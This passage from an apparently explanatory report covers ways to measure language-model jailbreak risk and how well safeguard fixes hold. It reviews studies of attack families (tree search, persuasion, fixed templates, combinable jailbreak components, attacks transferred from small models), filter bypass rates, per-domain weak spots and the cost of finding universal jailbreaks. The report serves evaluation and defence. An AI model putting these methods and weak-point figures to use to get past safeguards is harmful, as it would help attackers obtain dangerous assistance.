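Kurmus and colleagues' method applies directly to the software around the model, which has functions, calls and permission checks like any other program. With some changes, it can also describe an AI agent's tools. Suppose an agent reads web pages and can send email. Text on a hostile page might lead it to email out private data, which makes a path from the page to the outside world. A check in ordinary code that blocks every email until the user approves it would act as a barrier, but an instruction telling the model to ignore hostile pages would not, because the model may not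 follow it. Removing the email tool would eliminate that path.

### Why the counts stop at the text box

Most jailbreaks arrive as text, which gives the software metrics very little to count. Howard's scheme might treat a text box as a single channel with a weight of 1.0. A kernel has a fixed list of functions that a program may call, each with defined inputs, whereas a text box accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens.

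A percentage reduction needs a total, and text has no useful one. Nearly all of those 10^470 messages are gibberish, so a developer could truthfully report that almost no possible message works as an attack, both before and after any fix. Researchers therefore report the share of a chosen set of attacks that a safeguard blocks, such as Anthropic's figure of over 99% for one technique against Fable 5. This share depends on who chose the set and how. AIR was misleading, but two analysts applying it to the same program would at least start from the same number of bytes.

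AIR failed for a reason that also applies to models, perhaps more strongly. The program that Carlini, Barresi and colleagues tested had 128,929 gadgets before the defence, whereas people can phrase a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ways. Even a classifier with a tiny failure rate would therefore miss many phrasings. In practice, the failures cluster, so a single blind spot can let thousands of phrasings through.

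Counts of past flaws don't transfer well either. A published kernel vulnerability usually has a location, so Kurmus and colleagues could assign it to a function, but nobody can point to the part of a model that contains a jailbreak. It's also unclear whether two prompts that use the same trick in different words or languages count as one jailbreak or two, so developers can report different counts for the same prompts.

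The same request can also get different answers, because the software that runs a model usually picks each word partly at random. A function in a call graph is either reachable or not, but a model may refuse a request 199 times and answer it once, so the metric has to be the rate at which it answers, measured over repeated attempts.

Finally, a developer can't mark part of a finished model as unreachable. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but training determines which ones, and it doesn't confine dangerous knowledge to an identifiable group of them. A classifier in front of the model stops some attempts and misses others, so it isn't a barrier in Kurmus and colleagues' sense. Data filtering and removable parameters are the closest equivalents to deleting a kernel function, but a developer has to plan them before training.

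| Metric | Verdict for models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Howard's counts, one class at a time | Carries over | Access points, tools, input types and unguarded products are separate items that a developer can list |
| Reachable code in the software around the model | Carries over | This is ordinary code with functions, calls and permission checks |
| Basic Exploitation Test | Carries over | One successful attack proves a weakness, and a failed attempt proves little |
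| Manadhata and Wing's ratio | Carries over with changes | Developers can rank tools and access rights, but damage depends on the request and effort depends on the safeguards |
| Reachability applied to an agent's tools | Carries over with changes | Only checks in ordinary code count as barriers |
| What the remaining gadgets can do | Carries over with changes | The equivalent is a list of harmful tasks that attackers can still get help with, which testers must find by trying |
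| Share of gadgets that stay the same | Carries over with changes | The equivalent is the share of old attacks that still work unaltered, which covers replayed attacks only |
| Howard's single total | Does not carry over | It adds unlike things and counts a text box as one channel |
| AIR and gadget-count reduction | Does not carry over | Text has no agreed total, and a small remainder can be enough for an attack |
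| Number of past flaws in reachable code | Does not carry over | Jailbreaks have no location and no clear boundaries |
| Reachable parts of the model itself | Does not carry over | A developer can't wall off part of a finished model |

### Using the idea without a number

Some would say this matters little because attack surface was never mainly a number. *Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, describes Howard's original idea as a metaphor for assessing risk and finds that professionals mean different things by the phrase. Howard and colleagues left their general formula undefined because analysts may want to measure different things on different systems. They advised analysts to "start counting what is countable" and use the results for relative comparisons.

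*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), by Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues, describes the attack surface of a machine-learning system as a pipeline but does not score it. The system collects inputs, converts them into a form the model can use, runs the model and acts on the output. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. This description can help a developer find an overlooked weakness, such as a file converter that passes hidden text to the model or an old product that still runs without a classifier.

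This argument is convincing for design decisions. A company doesn't need a score to see that a customer service chatbot has no use for code execution and is safer without it. The argument is weaker when a company says that a fix has "reduced the attack surface", because people use the phrase in so many ways that nobody can check the claim. Kurmus and colleagues show how to make it checkable without settling on a score. Under their definition, the analyst must specify the attacker, where the attacker can enter and what would stop the attack.

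Even with a clear definition, attack-surface counts can miss the most common kind of model fix. When Anthropic added its new classifier to Fable 5, the access points, tools and types of input could all have stayed the same. Every count that carries over from software would then be identical before and after the fix, and only attacking the model again would reveal a difference.

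## Retesting the fix against attacks it was not built for

Developers and outside researchers have published five kinds of test that can show what a change to a model's safeguards achieved.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the reported attack | The fix blocks the attack that prompted it | Whether small changes to the attack get past |
| Try variants the fix has not seen | The fix covers more than the original wording | Other kinds of attack, and variants nobody thought of |
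| Let testers adapt to the new defence | These testers failed with the time and access they had | What more skilled or patient attackers could do |
| Replay old attacks | Earlier fixes still work | Anything new |
| Send harmless requests | The fix does more than make the model refuse everything | Harmless requests unlike those in the test |

When Anthropic fixed Fable 5 in June 2026, it published only one figure, a block rate of over 99%, which came from replaying the reported technique.

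### Replaying known attacks

Replaying an old attack takes little effort and can expose a serious oversight. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, which refused every harmful request made directly. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of the test requests, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. A developer who tested only direct requests would have given V4-Pro a perfect score. DeepSeek can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so it needed to replay old attacks before release.

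Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests, which repeat old tests after a change, to check that its safeguards still covered the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past GPT models. Half the prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. A model that had only learned to recognise its training attacks would tend to fail on that half.

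A fixed set of prompts like this one can exaggerate how much a new model has improved. OpenAI expects older models to score worse on it because the attackers designed the prompts to beat those models. The new model may have just as many weaknesses that these prompts don't test.

Replaying only the attacks that succeeded before a fix can also exaggerate the improvement, because some of them succeeded by chance. This may have happened when *ExploitGym* reran only the successful kernel exploits with defences on. For example, if 100 attacks each work half the time on both the old model and the new one, about 50 will succeed on the old model. If testers replay only those 50, about 25 will succeed on the new model. The fix seems to have stopped half the attacks, although both models are equally vulnerable.

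### Whether a fix generalises from a few examples

Attackers can reword a blocked attack, much as they can exploit a variant of a patched kernel flaw. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested, on six types of jailbreak, whether a developer could block a whole type after seeing only a few examples of it. For each type, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the observed examples. The researchers then used these imitations to retrain a classifier that checks requests before they reach the model it protects.

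Training the classifier on just one real example of each attack type, plus imitations of those examples, cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold on modified versions. Without the imitations, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with them.

These results were encouraging for the models of 2024, but the classifier had seen an example of every type in the test. Peng and colleagues also chose the modifications themselves and left open how attackers who knew about the method would respond. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a harder test, in which researchers leave one entire type of jailbreak out of the training data, then check whether the classifier detects it.

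*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested variants of harmful requests together with harmless requests. It used 400 harmful requests that open models had answered, 50 for each of eight models. For each one, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless "neighbours" that shared the request's structure or its alarming words.

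The researchers then applied four steering methods, which push a model towards refusing by adjusting its internal calculations as it runs. The table shows the results for Gemma 4B, a small Google model. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam that researchers often use to check for side effects.

| Fix applied to Gemma 4B | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
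| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |

With AdaSteer and AST, the model refuses similar shares of harmful requests, but with AST it also refuses more than 70% of the harmless neighbours. The general exam does not reliably detect this kind of damage. With CAST, exam accuracy fell by only half a point while the share of harmless neighbours answered fell by 22 points. With AlphaSteer, the model still answered nearly all the neighbours but lost 10 points on the exam, so a developer needs both checks.

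The unfixed model answered every original request but refused 18.2% of the harmful variants, so a fix should get credit only for refusals above that rate.

These results come from steering fairly small open models. Developers of hosted models more often describe retraining and classifiers, so the size of the side effects may differ a lot in those models. But the results cast doubt on tests that use only everyday requests. Peng and colleagues found that their best method barely increased refusals of ordinary chat messages, but those messages came from the same collection as the harmless examples they had trained the classifier on. Their test could have missed new refusals of harmless requests that closely resemble an attack.

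### Testers who adapt to the new defence

Adaptive testing has broken many published defences, some within hours of release, according to Peng and colleagues. The AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

OpenAI tests Astra with automated attackers that read its answers and change their approach over several turns. These attackers also played no part in the model's training. OpenAI scores the results by how many attempts the attacker gets. If the attacker gets ten, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is stricter than averaging over attempts, and closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

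The testing of GPT-5.6 shows that a model can remain vulnerable after a series of successful fixes. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing before launch, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Replaying the reported attacks would presumably have shown that the fixes worked, even though each new round of testing found another jailbreak.

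### Three Claude models under the same attacks

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence on three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The study compares releases rather than one model before and after a single fix, but the same measurement problems apply.

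Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to child safety. An open model without safeguards wrote the attacks, which fell into four families:

- Tree search tries many rewordings and pursues the most promising.
- Iterative refinement keeps reworking one prompt in response to refusals.
- Persuasion reframes the request once, without seeing the target's reply.
- Fixed templates disguise the request in a standard way, whatever the target does.

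An automated scorer flagged apparent successes. Five AI judges from different companies then reviewed each flagged answer, and Franco counted an answer as a success only if at least four judges found it harmful.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (partial tests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
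| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Only tree search and persuasion had complete results for all three models, so the last row is the fairest overall comparison. By that comparison, the newest model was the easiest to jailbreak.

Fixed templates almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts against each of two models, but tree search got past Opus 4.8's safeguards on about one request in twelve. Someone who tested only with templates would wrongly conclude that Opus 4.8 was close to unbreakable.

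The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows why a retest should include attacks other than the one that prompted the fix. Under tree search, the success rate on child-safety requests, an area where Fable 5 had been weak, fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. But the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63% across all requests, and from 0.1% to 4.6% on child-safety requests. When Franco combined the two attack families, the child-safety rate barely changed, from 5.15% to 5.02%. A developer who retested with tree search alone would have reported that the risk had almost halved, even though an attacker could have switched to persuasion and regained most of the lost success rate.

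The models were also weakest in different areas. Of the 55 subcategories, Opus 4.8 had its highest rate on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation (45.6%), and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%). An overall rate is therefore a poor guide for a company worried about one kind of misuse.

### What goes into the denominator

Franco divides successes by attempts, so the mix of attacks affects the result. Fixed templates make up about 70% of all attempts against Opus 4.8. Pooling all four attack families would give an attack success rate of about 2.0% instead of 5.76%. Developers could make any model look safer by adding thousands of weak attacks to the test.

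An attacker who can try both methods also succeeds on more requests than the combined rate of 8.19% suggests, because that rate counts each request twice, once per attack family. Tree search worked on 685 requests against Fable 5.1 and persuasion on 597. At least one of the two worked on 8.75% of requests if persuasion succeeded only where tree search also did, and on 16.4% if there was no overlap.

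Unanswered requests matter even more, because an empty reply can never count as harmful and so lowers the success rate. Fable 5 returned some text in only 56.1% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. The table shows the results when Franco excludes unanswered attempts.

| Attack and denominator | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
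| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better than the others under tree search largely because it declined to reply more often. Under persuasion, the large differences between models remain when only answered attempts are counted, so Franco treats them as real differences in robustness.

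Both denominators are useful. An attacker who gets no reply has failed, so 5.02% better describes what tree search achieves against Fable 5 as it stands. The 9.74% is more relevant to a developer who plans to make the model reply more often. A fix that only makes a model reply less often could lower the first figure without changing the second.

Comparing the models on answered attempts is still uneven, because each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 mostly didn't answer when a request was blatantly harmful, the prompts it did answer would be subtler and may be harder to resist.

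### Judges and attackers

The choice of judges can change which model looks weaker. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strictest of the five judges, confirmed only 20.0% of the answers it reviewed, while the other four confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. An answer that Gemini rejected could count as a success only if all four of the others called it harmful.

If one judge's vote were enough, the combined rate would be 10.39% for Opus 4.8 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1, making Opus 4.8 the weaker model. The order is the same with two votes but reverses with three or more. If all five judges had to agree, the rates would be 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate no matter how many votes are required.

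Judges also have to read the whole answer. In a sample of answers that all five judges had confirmed as harmful, Franco found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. These answers typically went on to supply what the attacker had asked for. A judge who read only the first lines would probably have counted them as safe.

The judges reviewed only the answers that the automated scorer had flagged. They could remove false successes but couldn't recover real ones that the scorer had missed, so Franco describes the published rates as lower bounds. No human has audited the rates at scale.

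Franco also tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5, using a newer attacker model, which complicates the comparison between the two. If the newer attacker is better, Fable 5.1 would look weaker than it is. For tree search, the scorer that guided the attack changed as well.

Franco gives reasons to think the attacker doesn't explain the whole difference. A stronger attacker should not have lowered the child-safety rate under tree search, so the drop is good evidence that Fable 5.1 improved there. Franco also argues that a stronger attacker should help about equally in every attack family, whereas persuasion improved far more than tree search. This argument is less convincing because persuasion gets only one try, so it may depend heavily on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can make up for poor writing with more attempts.

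The study is also inconsistent on this point. Its limitations section says the tree-search gap between the two Fable models disappears once unanswered attempts are excluded, but its results give 9.74% and 12.07%. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its exact size uncertain, and says attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question. Until someone does, the rise from 0.42% to 7.63% shouldn't be attributed to the new release alone.

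### Testing the whole pipeline

Franco's tests did not simulate production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, which would lower the success rates further. OpenAI also ran its published jailbreak tests of Astra without its production classifiers. Tests like these measure the model itself, but an attacker on a hosted service usually has to get past other safeguards too.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten jailbreak methods against models with filters on both the request and the answer. It used 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, such as a request for bomb-making instructions paired with one for a history of bomb technology.

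The table shows how six filters handled plain prompts and one code-based jailbreak of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Without a filter, the jailbreak produced harmful answers to 71% of the prompts.

| Filter | Plain harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Code-based attacks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% | 41% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 13% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |
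| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 100% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 2% |

A filter's performance on plain harmful prompts is a poor predictor of how it will handle jailbreaks. GradSafe caught 97% of the plain prompts but none of the disguised ones, while InjecGuard missed more than half of the plain prompts and caught every disguised one. PromptGuard caught both kinds every time because it flagged every prompt in the test, including the harmless ones.

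The last column is an upper limit on the attack's success, because it also includes prompts that passed the filter but got no harmful answer. With LlamaGuard, for instance, the attack succeeded on at most 13% of prompts, compared with 71% without a filter.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tested, and that earlier studies may have overstated the practical threat. The results for PromptGuard don't support this conclusion, but those for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model which they used as a filter, are better evidence. It let through at most 4% of the prompts from each attack on GPT-4o. It also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, though that rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, where fewer requests touch on sensitive topics.

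The conclusion applies mainly to replayed attacks. Most of these jailbreaks target a model's own refusals rather than a separate filter, and an attacker who knew about the filter could adapt. A real service also has to choose its filters in advance, so it doesn't benefit if a filter it didn't choose would have caught the attack.

A test of the whole pipeline should also include what happens after a block. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Franco's combined results, attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% against Fable 5. A test that treats every block as the end of the attack would miss the help an attacker gets from Opus 4.8, though that help may be less useful because Opus 4.8 is the weaker model.

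When attacks on the whole pipeline rarely succeed, that may depend on a single strong layer. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time with a classifier on and 60% with it off. An attacker who finds a way around the classifier would then succeed about 60% of the time. Testers can check for this only if the developer lets them turn layers off. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it this kind of access, as well as access to prototypes of the safeguards and the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors.

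## Measuring the effort a working attack still takes

Two models can have the same attack success rate even if one is much harder to break. If one gives harmful help on the first try and the other only on the tenth, a test that allows ten tries records a 100% success rate for both. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this example to argue that testers should also measure the attacker's effort. Researchers have tried measuring it in money, expert hours and computing power.

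### Reading security from a price

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker must do to break it. Ordinary software has no such number, because finding a flaw also depends on skill and luck. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's cost to break as the market price of a new vulnerability in it.

If someone collects a reward for finding a flaw, finding it probably cost them no more than the reward. Finding one probably costs more than the reward if nobody claims it, provided that capable people know about the offer and wouldn't rather sell to someone else.

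Brokers who buy undisclosed exploits have published price lists. In 2019, the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a full attack on an Android phone and up to $2 million for one on an iPhone. But brokers seldom disclose what they actually pay. Their offers also depend on demand, so a price can double because a new buyer arrives, even if the phone is no more secure.

Bounties have a similar weakness, because the company offering them decides what to pay. Google more than doubled its top reward for a kernel exploit between 2021 and August 2022, but that doesn't show that the kernel had become twice as hard to exploit. Prices also change too rarely to show what one fix achieved. A tester can get a more timely figure by searching for attacks and adding up what the search costs.

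### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, did this for four leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 jailbreak components, most of them adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 combinations that a program assembled at random and 500 that one experienced tester chose by hand.

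They ran the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they tested each combination in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. The combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it ran on all 72 requests. If it worked on at least 75% of them, the researchers counted it as universal in that domain.

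Automated graders counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The researchers compared the graders with human labels on 600 answers. The graders counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the published counts are probably too low.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of each, random search |
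|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Each jailbreak in the table is universal in at least one domain. The average cost is the total spent on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

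A skilled attacker would need far fewer tries than a random search. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 2% of the random combinations and 46% of the expert's were universal. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any model. Both methods did best in the same domains, so a random search may be enough to find a model's weakest areas, although it greatly understates how weak they are.

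The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cover only attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because these cost too much to run at this scale, but note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In Franco's tests, adaptive tree search got harmful answers from Fable 5 on about 5% of requests. Those tests used a different set of requests and counted individual answers, whereas a universal jailbreak has to meet a much stricter standard.

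The researchers also did not check whether the jailbroken answers were correct. They cite newer research in which the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking disappears as models become more capable.

### How the cost formula works

The average cost covers a whole batch of jailbreaks. A real attacker may need only one, in a particular domain, and may want to be confident that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues estimate that attacker's cost with a formula, which in words is:

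cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

A candidate is one combination of components. The price per attempt depends on the number of tokens and what the developer charges for access to the model.

The attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. Survivors get a longer test of 103 requests, which includes the original 8. The researchers chose 103 as enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If s is the average chance of passing the short test, then:

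attempts per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

The researchers find the number of candidates per success by dividing the number of candidates by the sum of their weights. A candidate's weight is its chance of passing the short test multiplied by its chance of passing the long one. When estimating the chance of passing the long test, the researchers treat a measured success rate of 50% or less as zero and a rate of 90% or more as 100%.

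The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful candidates resemble one another. The overlap ρ between candidates u and v is the number of components they share divided by the number of different components they contain between them, ignoring any that every candidate has. The factor is then:

redundancy factor = Σᵤ Σᵥ (wᵤ × wᵥ × ρᵤᵥ) ÷ Σᵥ wᵥ²

Suppose ten of 1,000 candidates have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. The attacker then goes through 100 candidates per success. If a tenth of all candidates pass the short test, each candidate takes 17.5 attempts on average. At 5 cents per attempt, the cost per success is $87.50 before correcting for redundancy. If the ten successful candidates have nothing in common, the redundancy factor is 1 and the cost is unchanged. If each pair has an overlap of one half, the factor is 5.5 and the cost rises to about $481. If all ten contain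 the same components, the factor is 10 and the cost is $875.

Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations on one idea are a single weakness. This describes the model sensibly, but it doesn't follow from their assumption that an attacker tries candidates in random order. Such an attacker will, on average, find one of ten near-copies among 1,000 candidates as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. Counting the near-copies as one makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool of candidates, which might not contain the shared idea at all. It also matters to a developer, who could perhaps block all ten with one fix.

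The table shows the formula's results for the two models that broke.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

If the attacker skips the short test and runs every candidate through the long one, the costs rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates are about 5 to 11 times as high as those with the short test, even though the safeguards and jailbreaks are the same. Changing the length of the long test changes the cost almost proportionally. In all these variations, Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

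The estimates are therefore more useful for comparisons than as actual prices. They also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out wages. Because the formula multiplies everything by the price per attempt, a developer that doubled its prices would double the estimated cost of breaking its model. Anyone comparing a model before and after a fix would have to hold the price constant.

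*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, reports that the cost of breaking a model differs more than a hundredfold between models. This compares measured costs for the models that were broken with an estimated minimum of about $14,000 for those that weren't.

### A fix that covered one domain

Timm and colleagues also tested Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert-guided combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, including explosives, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

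A filter aimed at biology may explain the improvement. When the researchers sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5's service rejected more than 80% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything. It rejected fewer than 10% of the radiological and nuclear requests and none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. The researchers give no matching figures for Grok 4.3, so they can't show that the filter was new.

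Filtering some requests doesn't necessarily make a domain hard to jailbreak. The service also rejected about 39% of the plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was still the domain where jailbreaking Grok 4.5 took the least effort.

For some requests, an attacker needs no jailbreak and at most has to ask again. The researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, and Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 more technical ones. Seven of those 15 concerned radiological and nuclear threats.

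### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, it tested two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to make the model comply with a high share of the requests it was trained to refuse. The specialists needed 10 minutes to find one for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

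This is good evidence that the later system was harder to break, but the two times measure different kinds of work. The tester found and used a publicly known attack on the earlier system, whereas the later one required developing a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak and the developer did nothing, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

Xander Davies of AISI calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". In his conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he says one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. He also says that among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its own testers to develop an attack like the 7-hour one.

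These figures are now old for this field, and AISI had not published a second edition of its trends report by late October 2026. More recently, its testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in GPT-5.6 before launch. They developed some of these within hours, according to Penligent. The jailbreaks apparently did not reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive security.

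FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost at least $14,200. If a specialist charging $200 an hour could find one in ten hours, it would cost $2,000, far less than that estimate. Both figures can be correct because FAR.AI's minimum applies to someone who searches its combinations at random, while AISI's testers could design new attacks. Before releasing the model, OpenAI also fixed the attacks that AISI had reported, so finding another may have taken longer.

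### Plotting success against computing

The hours an attack takes depend on who carries it out, so Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the computation it uses. Counting attempts, as OpenAI later did for GPT-6 Astra, gives every attempt equal weight, even though one can require many times as much computation as another.

Ehghaghi and colleagues allow each attack between one and ten attempts and plot the share of harmful requests on which it has succeeded against the average amount of computing used per request so far. They call this a risk-compute curve. A curve that rises steeply near the left edge means that attackers can succeed with little computing.

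They estimate the computing for each run of a model from its size:

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

An attack's total computing includes running the target model, any second model that rewrites the prompt, and any extra calculations needed to work on the target's internals. It is also supposed to include running the model that judges the answers. One useful summary is the amount of computing an attacker needs to succeed on half of the requests.

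The researchers tested three attacks on ten fairly small open models. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Computing for 50% success, 0.5 billion parameters | Computing for 50% success, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten attempts, small and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% and 73% |
| Rewrites the prompt after each refusal | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% and 97% |
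| Fixed templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% and 94% |

The larger model is 20 times as hard to break with the attack that takes the most effort, but less than three times as hard with templates. An attacker who can choose will use templates, so making one attack harder helps little while an easier one still works.

Even the twentyfold increase comes largely from how the researchers count effort. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 14 times as much computing regardless of how well the model refuses. The fall in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists that attack more.

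The study also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. That training raised the computing needed for 50% success from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations for the prompt-rewriting attack, and from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion for templates. But it made the attack on the model's internals easier. That attack never reached 50% success against the original, but it did against the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations. The researchers think this is because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas this attack produces text unlike anything in that training. With templates, the computing needed also varied by a factor of up to about five between kinds of harm, and cybercrime was among those that needed the least.

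Later training can also reverse earlier gains. Tulu 3, another open model, went through several stages of training after learning to predict text. Attack templates succeeded within ten attempts on 50% of requests after the first of these stages and on 90% after the last. The computing needed to succeed on 50% of requests fell by about half.

The absolute figures should be treated with some caution. A single use of the researchers' 8-billion-parameter judge on about 2,000 tokens takes roughly 32 trillion operations by their own formula, which is more than several of the totals they report for entire attacks. Comparisons within the study are probably more reliable. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not test any closed frontier model or any attacks that adapt to a specific defence.

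All these attacks are cheap. The most expensive kind took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or 1.5 to 5 cents per request at an assumed $1 an hour. An attacker targeting a hosted model would pay the developer's prices and also have to get past the developer's classifiers.

### Costs that fall while the model stays the same

Money, hours, computing and bounties each capture part of an attacker's effort, and all four can change when the model doesn't.

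| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out | What can lower it without a change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on a search | The bill for running attacks | Wages and the cost of building tools | Lower access prices or a better choice of attacks |
| Expert hours | Skilled work on a new attack | Computing, and differences between testers | A published jailbreak or an automated method |
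| Computing | The calculations each attack needs | Human work and access prices | Preparing the attack on a smaller model |
| Bounty prices | What a buyer offers for a result | Failed attempts, and people who won't sell | More people or AI agents looking for flaws |

Finding an attack costs far more than reusing it. In FAR.AI's random search, the average universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $278 to find. Someone who copies it from a forum pays only for the requests. The cost to break the model can therefore fall from hundreds of dollars to almost nothing in a day, although the developer may also see the post and block the jailbreak.

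Attackers can also carry an attack over from another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and then used them on the much larger Qwen3-8B. The attacks worked on 15% of requests, and most of the computing was done on the small model, which kept the total low. More preparation did not raise the success rate much.

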